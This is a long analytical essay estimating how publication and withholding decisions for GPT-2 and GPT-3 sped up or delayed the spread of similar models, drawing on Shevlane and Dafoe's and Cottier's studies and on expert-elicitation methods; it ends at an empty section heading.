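Withholding the weights of a finished model is one of the few decisions with an almost certain counterfactual date. If OpenAI had released everything on February 14, anyone could have downloaded the largest model that day. They had to wait until August 22 for a comparable one, so the decision delayed people who depended on a download by just over six months. Shevlane puts the delay at about 4 to 7 months. The lower figure roughly matches the wait for Grover, which people could get by email, and the upper one matches the wait for Salesforce's model.

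An assistant professor at New York University had told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. This was about right for the work itself, since Grover took less than two months. A shared copy took longer to appear because somebody also had to decide to make one, find the computing power and choose to release the result.

The Brown students' copy came two and a half months before OpenAI released the original. The copies may have shortened the delay by more than that, because they may also have led OpenAI to release the original sooner. OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its plan even though larger models had appeared, but a senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

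It is much less clear whether the six months prevented any harm. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but noted that it could not be aware of every threat. By then, the Brown students' model had been public for more than two months. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a later essay about the decision by Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019. Clark compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

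### The Goldilocks zone

The six-month delay applies only to people who needed to download the model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a general account of who gains from a publication. It focuses on people who might misuse AI, but most of its reasoning applies to any recipient.

An actor gains little if it would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. It might make the discovery independently or hear of it from somebody who had. An actor also gains little if it cannot use what it reads. That depends on whether it follows and understands the research, and on how much more money, equipment and know-how it would need. Publication therefore matters most to actors who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability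 the "Goldilocks zone". For an actor who can use the published material, the gain in time is roughly:

speed-up = time to get the capability another way − time to put the published version to use

The zone covers different actors depending on what the developer publishes. Suppose a strong laboratory would have reached the insight behind a new model a year later, and a graduate student would never have reached it. Publishing the insight saves the laboratory a year, but the student gains only if somebody pays for the training. Now suppose the insight is already public, and the laboratory's engineers could write the training code in two weeks and the student in six months. If either could get published code running in one week, publishing the code saves the laboratory one week and the student nearly six months. A novice cannot run the code and gains nothing.

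| What the developer publishes | Strong laboratory | Graduate student | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Large gain, unless it was about to have the same idea | Small gain without money for training | No direct gain |
| Code | Small gain, because it can write its own | Large gain, if computing power is available | Little or no gain |
| Weights | Saves a training run it could afford | Large gain, because the training is already done | Large gain once somebody provides an easy way to use them |

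The zone can stretch in either direction. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very strong actors gain from reading about it. In the "script kiddie" case, named after attackers who run other people's programs without understanding them, the published item is so easy to use that the zone includes novices.

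Novices often benefit from a model because someone else has made it easy to use. In May 2019 Adam King launched a website where anyone could type a prompt and have the newly released 355-million-parameter model continue it. The Brown students put up a similar page for their full-size copy in August.

This reasoning suggests that GPT-2's staged release slowed weaker actors and may have sped up stronger ones. On the first day, OpenAI published the insight that a larger model of a familiar type could write coherent text. It held back the weights and training code, which would have helped people like Leahy most.

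Publication can help defenders too, and Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same two tests to them. Defenders also need a remedy that works and that people will adopt. Many uses of AI exploit social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice, which are much harder to change than a faulty program. Zellers argued that Grover supplied a remedy because a version of it could detect fake articles. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that an attacker could use a public detector to find the articles it missed.

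Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have each researcher ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make, which keeps two laboratories from each using the other as an excuse. But this is a rule for making decisions, and anyone estimating by how many months one paper changed the spread of a capability has to consider what the other group would have published.

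### Why the copies prove so little about anyone else

Gokaslan and colleagues concluded from their success that an overwhelming number of people could replicate GPT-2. What they had shown was that two computer science students could do it with free computing from Google. Leahy got his without any formal qualifications, which suggests that a dishonest applicant might have managed it as well. The Brown students' application through the programme's website failed, however, and they succeeded only after finding somebody at their university who knew its head. A spammer without such contacts would have needed perhaps $10,000 to $50,000 and the skill to use it. A government would hardly have noticed the expense. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider the whole population of possible wrongdoers instead of only the most capable, and a few successful copies do not reveal how many of the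 others the delay stopped. (The cost barrier was far higher for GPT-3, which took over 100 times as much computing power to train.)

The public copies are also an unrepresentative sample. Students and academics publish because they want credit, while a propaganda agency with its own model would have kept it secret. People who tried and failed, or who never tried because of the cost, mostly left no record either.

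OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 also helped prompt the copies that seemed to undermine it. Zellers built Grover partly because OpenAI had offered his team only restricted access to GPT-2. Leahy said OpenAI had surrounded the model with a mystique that made copying it exciting. If OpenAI had released the weights in February, these people would have had much less reason to train their own, and the Brown students would have had no Grover code to adapt. Withholding the weights delayed people who wanted to download them, but it also led several others to learn how to build such a model and publish their code.

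The effect of the announcement is even harder to estimate, because it requires guessing what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing. Two weeks earlier, Google researchers had written that their related design might one day generate realistic long articles. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Google was close behind, which encouraged them to announce first. If they were right, Google might have shown a similar model within months, probably without any warning about misuse. If not, the GPT-2 paper may have brought the next large models forward by much more than the six months by which OpenAI delayed the downloads.

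## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: the first estimates in months

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020, gave early users hosted access that summer and never released the weights. Anyone who wanted such a model on their own machines had to train one or wait for someone else to train and share one. In a study for Rethink Priorities finished in December 2022, Ben Cottier followed the organisations that tried to train one. Cottier also estimated the effects of several publication decisions in months, with 90% intervals.

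Rethink Priorities estimated that the work took about 500 hours, including interviews or emails with some 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Cottier warned that many of the estimates spanned a factor of ten and that many conclusions rested on argument and intuition.

### Which models counted, and when the clock started

Cottier needed a rule for which models to count. In the study, a GPT-3-like model predicts text one piece at a time, uses all its parameters on every piece (some other designs switch on only part of the network), and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, with enough text for its size. GPT-3 itself took about three times that minimum, according to a standard approximation:

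operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes during training. Cottier used computing as a stand-in for ability because developers had tested their models on different tasks and in different languages. This measure is rough because a developer can waste computing.

He examined nine models closely, including GPT-3, and all but two met the definition. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, fell short because it was trained on far less text than GPT-3, although it had more parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B was too small. It came from EleutherAI, a research collective that Connor Leahy co-founded after his attempt to copy GPT-2. A less detailed survey added other models, such as HyperClova.

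| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | about May 2021 | May 2021 | Perhaps as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | about June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
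| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar at first, later weaker |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar at first, later weaker |

Rethink Priorities drew two main lags from these cases. DeepMind had a better model 7 months after the GPT-3 paper, and outside researchers could get the weights of an equally good one after 23 months. The two lags end at different events, however. The 7 months run until DeepMind finished training Gopher, which it then kept to itself for a year, while the 23 months run until Meta published. Cottier also guessed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before announcing it. With that date, we can measure both lags in the same ways:

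| How to measure the lag | Gopher | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3's paper to the end of the other model's training | 7 months | about 19 months |
| From paper to paper | about 19 months | 23 months |
| From end of training to end of training | about 14 months | about 27 months |

The last row is the fairest for judging who could build such a model, but it depends on a guess about when OpenAI finished.

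### Was OPT-175B really as good?

The 23-month lag also depends on whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) called their model comparable to GPT-3. They ran 16 standard tests but left two out of the averages because each seemed to systematically favour one model. OPT-175B's plotted average roughly followed GPT-3's when the prompt contained only the task, but fell behind when the prompt also included one or more worked examples. This shortfall matters because learning from a few examples in the prompt was the ability that had made GPT-3 stand out.

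On average, OPT-175B only just met Cottier's two-point threshold. Cottier later commented that if he were starting the project again, he would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

If OPT-175B is excluded, the next candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu announced in August 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about 1, 4 and 9 percentage points on three tests, but they had an incentive to pick favourable ones. Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3, but he had spent only about two hours on the question. Researchers still had to apply for the weights, as they did for OPT-175B. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, Cottier knew of no clearly better model that anyone could download without applying. The lag to an open match is 23 months, 26 months or more than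 29 months, depending on how good and how open the match has to be.

Much of that time had little to do with what OpenAI published. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), and he attributed the difference mainly to better chips that NVIDIA had released in between. Including experiments and failed runs, he put the totals at $49 million and $6 million. EleutherAI had set out to make a full-size copy of GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, lent it chips for free, but there were never enough because of CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, put the chance that the team had the skills for a full-size copy at 40 to 50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident, but he gave the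 team a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough computing power from the start.

### How early was GPT-3?

To estimate the speed-up from the lags, Cottier first estimated when people in the field, just before GPT-3 appeared, would have expected a model that used as much computing. He took a graph by the research group Epoch of the computing used for well-known AI models, removed GPT-3 and everything after it, and extended the trend lines with a straight edge.

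Before GPT-3, the computing used to train language models had been growing by 0.8 powers of ten a year, or about sixfold. GPT-3 used roughly 14 times as much as the trend line gave for its date. At the old rate, the line would have needed another 17 months to get there:

months early = 12 × log₁₀(GPT-3's computing ÷ the trend's computing) ÷ yearly growth in powers of ten

12 × log₁₀(14) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 17

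The estimate depends heavily on which models the trend includes. Cottier tried five versions of the trend and weighted them by how relevant and reliable he thought they were.

| Models in the trend | When the line reaches GPT-3's computing | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models since the start of deep learning | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
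| All AI models since the start of deep learning | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |
| All AI models, recent years only | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 25 months. The last row contributes 7.5 of those months despite its small weight. Without that row, the average would be about 19 months.

Cottier thought 25 months was probably too long. A trend line runs through the middle of the data, but GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time, and models that used ten times the trend's computing were common, as Google's chatbot Meena had in January 2020. For a second estimate, he asked when the main language-model line would have reached a tenth of GPT-3's computing. The answer was late July 2020, only 2 months after GPT-3. The 15-month difference between 17 months and 2 is the time a tenfold increase takes at 0.8 powers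 of ten a year.

The third estimate came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory and thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier read this as 12 months, though he acknowledged that the researcher was not directly saying when the field had expected GPT-3. The remark is about how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories.

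He gave the three estimates weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9, or about 11 months early

The weights matter a good deal. If the first two estimates swapped weights, the result would be about 15 or 16 months.

### Where the interval of 5 to 17 months came from

Cottier gave each of the three estimates a 90% margin of 10 months either way, and after combining them he reported an interval of 5 to 17 months, which is only 6 months either way. The margin shrank because the calculation treated the three errors as independent. Independent errors partly cancel, since one estimate may be too high while another is too low, so we add the squares of the weighted margins and take the root:

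√((0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²) = √38 ≈ 6 months

If all three erred together, nothing would cancel and the weighted margins would simply add up:

0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 months

The interval would then be 1 to 21 months. The right width is probably somewhere in between. The first two estimates use the same data and largely the same line, so a mistake in that line would affect both. If the errors in those two move together and the researcher's opinion is independent, the margin is about 8 months and the interval about 3 to 19. Cottier acknowledged that the overlap should have made his interval wider.

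The 10-month margin is doubtful. Cottier calculated it as the standard deviation of the dates from the five trend lines after dropping the 75-month one, which he had kept in the average. One standard deviation on each side covers only about 68% of a normal distribution. A 90% margin would be over 16 months, and with that margin even three independent estimates would give a final margin of 10 months.

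Averaging also assumes that all three estimates are imperfect measurements of the same thing. But the estimates of 2 and 25 months rest on different assumptions about what people expected, and one of those assumptions may simply be right. If we keep Cottier's margins but treat his weights as the chances that each estimate is right, the 90% range runs from about 6 months late to 31 months early.

### Early arrival and speed-up

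A model can arrive 11 months ahead of a trend without speeding up any other developer by 11 months. The trend gives a date by which people might have expected some developer to train a model with this much compute. How much GPT-3 sped up a particular developer, such as DeepMind, depends on what that developer would have done without it.

If DeepMind had already planned a model of this size for December 2020, GPT-3 would still have been 11 months early for the field, but it would not have sped DeepMind up at all. It could have sped Google up by much more than 11 months if Google had enough chips but would otherwise have ignored larger language models for another three years. The trend describes the whole field rather than any one company's plans, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

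How early GPT-3 arrived is still useful evidence. If several rivals had been about to train similar models, GPT-3 would probably have been close to the trend, and they could have learned little from its paper. Cottier thought GPT-3 was early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for the computing and to solve the engineering problems. Google could have paid too, but it probably saw no reason to do so before GPT-3.

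Shevlane reported that some researchers who worried about misuse drew a similar conclusion. OpenAI had treated the weights as the danger, assuming that the paper contained no truly new insight, but these researchers thought the paper was the greater risk because it showed so many people the benefits of scale.

### What each published or withheld item was worth

For individual items, Cottier estimated how much time a smaller developer saved because OpenAI had published the item, or lost because nobody had.

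| Item | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, published | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% of the computing cost saved | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
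| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, not available | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, released in 2022 | People adapting models to particular tasks | half a month saved | 0 to 2 months |

Cottier derived the 8% from two opinions and an adjustment. He first guessed that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's computing, while a researcher at an industry laboratory suggested about 10%. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which yields 16%. He then halved it, because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. He put the saving for a copy of GPT-3 at about $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

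Meta's experience is consistent with a modest estimate. Zhang and colleagues largely followed GPT-3's published settings to reduce the risk of unstable training, which spared them a search for their own. They still needed people who could rescue a failing run, because they had to lower the learning rate several times when the model's errors suddenly grew, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months.

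EleutherAI also copied its settings from GPT-3 because it could not afford to search for its own. Rethink Priorities estimated in the study's summary that this saved one month, with an interval of zero to three months, while Cottier's fuller account gives two weeks. The difference is small compared with either interval, but it shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the estimate.

The estimates for code rest mainly on how long the projects took. EleutherAI's programmers, mostly part-time, worked on their training code from December 2020 until February 2022. Cottier reasoned that OpenAI's code would have saved them more than a month, though they would still have had to adapt it to their own chips. Meta's logbook covers only about 11 weeks, and its engineers had more experience, so the code would have saved them less time.

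Cottier knew that removing duplicates from the Pile, a large collection of text that EleutherAI assembled and published, had taken several days. He guessed that all the work on the data took at least ten times as long.

The figure for weights is the estimated effect of releasing models similar to GPT-3 two years after it, when researchers could already do much of their work through hosted models and GLM-130B was about to appear. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners ever had GPT-3's own weights. Cottier expected no significant effect on the race to train larger models, because having an old model's weights does not give a developer more chips or engineers. He was also 90% confident that publishing training code this late would bring the leading laboratories' next models forward by no more than a month, because they had their own code.

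Adding up EleutherAI's rows would overstate the time more openness could have saved, because people can work on code and data at the same time. EleutherAI was also short of chips. If its programmers had finished two months earlier and then waited two months for hardware, the published code would have saved them a lot of work without changing the date.

### Diffusion cascades

The items also affect one another. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade, in which other developers publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods that gradually supply what the first developer withheld. OpenAI did not explain the software it used to spread GPT-3's training over many chips, but NVIDIA's Megatron code was already public. In April 2021, NVIDIA researchers and their colleagues described how to extend the approach to thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all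 used the code. Black found it frustrating to work with but fast, and was glad to have it.

Data spread in the same way. EleutherAI built the Pile for its own models, and Meta then used part of it for OPT-175B. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, but wasn't sure it had saved any time. Zhang and colleagues at Meta found the Pile full of duplicates and left out many of its parts because they seemed to make training unstable or were otherwise unsuitable.

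Cottier used the cases to rate how much each kind of item had sped up the spread, on a scale of 1 to 5. Software tools got 5, the details that accumulate over many papers got 4, and datasets and smaller models got 3 each. On this view, a developer that withholds only its weights does not stop the cascade. The cascade also makes each decision harder to assess, because an item's effect depends on what others publish later. For example, OpenAI's unreleased code mattered less after April 2021 because of what others had published.

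### Six months for DeepMind and Google

The study's best-known figure, the speed-up of six months (1 to 18) for DeepMind and Google, concerns two laboratories that needed none of these items. Cottier started from the 11 months by which GPT-3 seemed early and lowered the figure by judgement, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Interest in such models had also been growing since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published BERT, another language model, and a trend in computing does not fully capture that growth. Cottier widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning in 2020.

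The most direct evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the last author of the Gopher paper. Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" towards a model of Gopher's size. But in the same message, he said that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined DeepMind in October 2019, more than half a year before the GPT-3 paper. They wanted the models for research on communicating with AI systems and aligning them. So GPT-3 apparently added support to an existing project. Irving did not say how much time the push saved, and it could have been two months or a year.

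The timing of other models also gives some support. As far as Cottier knew, nobody announced a GPT-3-like model for a year after GPT-3, and then several companies did. A year is more than enough time for such a project (Meta's took an estimated 78 days up to the end of training), so most of these projects probably began after the GPT-3 paper. A rival might have had a similar model ready in May 2020 and held it back to add something new. Cottier thought this was less than 50% likely, because he would have expected the improved version within another six months, and none came. Turc thought somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but could not guess when, or whether Google would have made it a priority.

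Cottier used the researcher's "about a year" remark twice, first in the 11-month starting point and again as support for the six months. He noted that it had little influence on the starting point.

A single figure for both companies is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Cottier concluded that DeepMind was already noticing the value of scale when GPT-3 appeared, while Google was paying less attention. DeepMind had a better model after 7 months and Google after about 18. If Cottier is right, Google learned more from GPT-3 than DeepMind did, so GPT-3 should have sped Google up by more.

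Cottier gave the same best guess of six months, with the same interval, for how long it would have taken anyone else to build a model as capable as GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers. This conflicts with the best guess that knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months. DeepMind was the fastest rival and took seven months with the papers, so without that saving it would have needed 13, and Google would have needed about 24. For both guesses to hold, a third developer would have had to match GPT-3 within six months without the papers. Both intervals include 13 months, so the two claims can be reconciled, but not if both figures are six months.

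### Insiders, the paper and the publicity

Even if the six-month figure were exactly right, it would not show what OpenAI could have changed. DeepMind and Google could have learned about GPT-3 from people who knew of it before May 2020, from the paper, or from the excitement in July over demonstrations of the hosted model. Irving did not specify which of these he meant.

The dates do not separate the effect of the paper from that of the publicity. OpenAI had deliberately written a dull paper and published no blog post with it. Until July 11, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their peak later that month. DeepMind trained Gopher over 920 hours in November and December 2020, more than five months after the paper and more than three after the peak in publicity. Either interval was long enough to prepare a training run. Staff were also moving between the laboratories. Irving had come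 to DeepMind from OpenAI in the month when Cottier thinks GPT-3 finished training.

If the paper persuaded DeepMind's managers, OpenAI could have delayed the push by withholding the paper. If the July demonstrations persuaded them, OpenAI could have published the paper and kept the hosted model closed. If the news had already reached DeepMind through staff and rumour, neither choice would have delayed the push much. The six months cover all three channels, so they probably overestimate what OpenAI could have prevented by withholding the paper alone.

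### The months before publication

OpenAI and DeepMind had both already delayed their papers. Cottier allowed three months for testing a finished model and writing it up. He guessed that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, so OpenAI could have published in January 2020, four months before it did. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published a year later, a delay of nine months after the three-month allowance.

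A senior OpenAI employee confirmed to Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards very advanced AI. The employee thought that a delay of months "doesn't really count", but described the strain of waiting when another laboratory might publish first. DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less certain. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier supposed that the paper was late for the same reason.

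Three months may be too short an estimate of the normal time between finishing training and publishing. Meta wanted to share OPT-175B and still took four months to publish after training ended. If four months is normal, the delays shrink to three and eight months.

Cottier thought it likely that both delays had significantly slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models, but he did not estimate by how much. The case seems stronger for the GPT-3 delay. A laboratory waiting for a reason to scale up got it four months late, so it could have started as much as four months late. Naver and AI21 Labs had already announced models of GPT-3's size before the Gopher paper came out, so they evidently hadn't needed it.

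### Forecasts of closed publication

Cottier also made forecasts that people can check, unlike the speed-up estimates. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would be more closed on average than in 2022, in every year from 2023 until AI transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He expected them to protect their technical lead and trade secrets, avoid regulators' attention and limit misuse. He was 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models.

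Both forecasts have held up well so far. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and its training data, compute and method. Two months later, Google announced PaLM 2 without disclosing its size, though it had disclosed PaLM's. Google has since released the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its flagship. OpenAI released model weights again in August 2025, but not those of its best models.

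Cottier also predicted, with 70% confidence, that for five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread its own. Meta did this at first, followed by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. He expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of everyone else. Moonshot's position in 2026 suggests that this estimate was too high, at least for well-funded followers, although Cottier had not specified which developers would count as leaders and which as followers.

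Cottier's method has become harder to repeat as developers have grown more secretive. All nine developers in the study had published their models' design and training settings, so Cottier could calculate how much computing each model's training took and see who had copied what. For a leading closed model in 2026, an outsider has to estimate the computing before asking whether the model came early.

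## Asking practitioners, and how wide the intervals should be

Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 depended partly on a few private conversations. In one, a researcher said that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in its direction "about a year earlier", but added that it was hard to know for sure and that other groups were already training larger models every few months. The researcher gave no range. Cottier added one based on trend lines, so it doesn't show how sure the researcher was.

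Risk analysts in fields such as nuclear safety have procedures for turning opinions like this into probabilities. They call the work expert elicitation.

### What practitioners know, and what distorts it

Someone who worked at a rival laboratory may know whether managers had already approved a larger model, how many chips they had reserved, and what was delaying the project. Irving knew that DeepMind was scaling up its language models before the GPT-3 paper, and Black knew that EleutherAI was short of chips. An interviewer should collect such facts before asking for an estimate in months, because a start date or a purchase order is much easier to check.

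The opinion itself is less reliable, because nobody at DeepMind lived through a 2020 without GPT-3 and even an insider has to imagine it. Hindsight makes this harder. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, asked students how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An engineer who now finds the benefits of scale obvious may likewise remember expecting them in 2019, and so underestimate what GPT-3 changed.

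Loyalty can bias answers in either direction. A rival's staff may prefer to think they would have developed the capability anyway, while the first developer's staff may like to think they changed the field (or dislike the idea, if they worry about speeding up AI). People also remember an impressive demonstration better than a budget proposal their managers turned down, although the proposal may be better evidence of what the laboratory would have done.

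The interviewer can influence the answer too. Black first told Cottier that EleutherAI "probably" could have copied GPT-3 with more chips, which Cottier took to mean a chance above 50%. Black gave the figure of 40 to 50% after reading a draft in which Cottier doubted the claim. He may have been right to lower his estimate, but the new one is not independent of Cottier's view.

Practitioners also learn from each other. If ten engineers all heard the same talk about why their company scaled up, asking all ten adds little. For *n* people whose errors have the same spread and a correlation of *ρ* with each other:

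spread of the average error = spread of one person's error × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*)

If people's errors are independent, averaging ten people's estimates reduces the spread of the error to 32% of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces it only to 74%, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 71%.

### How a structured elicitation works

The analyst first defines the quantity with a specific question, such as "Suppose OpenAI had told nobody outside the company about GPT-3 until May 2021, but its staff had still changed jobs as they actually did. In what month would Google have finished training a model that matched GPT-3's average score on these tests?" Asking "How much did GPT-3 speed up Google?" would be too vague.

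Participants can misunderstand a term even when it has been carefully defined. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey in 2025 about whether AI could speed up AI research. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to define a threefold acceleration, but still saw signs that some participants had understood the concept differently. One precaution, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, is to have a few people answer a draft aloud and explain what they think each question means.

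The analyst then asks for quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, and the 95% quantile is the value they think has a 5% chance of being too low. Together they form a 90% interval. Many analysts ask for the extremes before the median, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. A separate question should cover the chance that the development would never have happened, since "never" can't be expressed as a number of months.

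Experts first answer separately, because in a group the most senior person may speak first and the others may adjust their answers to match. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), they then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ and privately revise their own. The analyst averages the revised answers. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private answers, but a facilitator then helps the group agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.

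Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, devised a method that gives more weight to experts who perform well on questions with known answers. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the question of interest and also for a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest quantile, and 5% above that. With *pᵢ* for these expected shares and *sᵢ* for the observed shares over *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates:

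*D* = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large. To get the expert's weight, the analyst multiplies this score by another for how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off may get no weight.

Suppose there are 20 seed questions. For one expert, the numbers of true answers in the four bands are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which gives a calibration score of about 0.62. For another, they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half the true answers lie outside the expert's 90% intervals, and the score is about 0.00014. This second expert gets practically no weight, however narrow the intervals. Analysts still disagree about how much Cooke's weights improve on a simple average when they test both on new questions.

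For publication decisions, the seed questions could be about other lags, such as how long it will take a downloadable model to match the current leader on a given test. They should resemble the main question as closely as possible, because people who are good at estimating training costs may not be good at estimating what a rival's managers would have done.

### How often the ranges are too narrow

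People's ranges usually contain the truth less often than they should. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from finance executives. The actual return fell inside their 80% intervals only 36% of the time. Forecasts from the same quarter concern the same return, so they amount to far fewer than 13,300 independent tests, but the survey ran for ten years.

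Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. How people are asked for a range affects how overconfident it is. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked specialists in disease and ecology for a low value, a high value and a best guess, then asked how confident they were in the range. After the researchers converted the answers to 80% intervals, the intervals contained the truth 68% of the time.

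In a bell-shaped distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side, and a 50% interval extends 0.67. If someone's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, they need to be about 2.4 times as wide. This would widen Cottier's range for how early GPT-3 was from 5 to 17 months to about −4 to 26 months. There is no evidence that Cottier was this overconfident, but there is also no record of seed questions to show otherwise.

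The evidence on AI forecasts mostly concerns whether people's central estimates were right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. By Todd's own count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, except on one cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

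An error in the central estimate matters here because it biases the estimated speed-up in a predictable direction. Someone who expects AI to progress too slowly will also overestimate how long a rival would have taken without the publication, and so overestimate how much the publication sped the rival up.

### How wording moves the dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Taken literally, these are almost the same event, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

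Grace and her colleagues could not explain the gap of almost seventy years. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the others had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the same effect in the raw answers. Respondents who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, but those who gave probabilities put the median chance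 within 20 years at only 30%.

Analysts could ask a practitioner "How many months did GPT-3 save you?", which implies that it saved some, or "What is the chance that you would have had such a model by the end of 2021 anyway?", which draws attention to the plans that already existed. If the wording mattered as much here as in the survey, the same person might say 6 months or 12. Analysts can give each version to a random half of the group and report both results. With only three practitioners, they cannot measure the effect of the wording, so they should ask each person both questions and have them resolve any conflict between their answers.

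### Combining several people's answers

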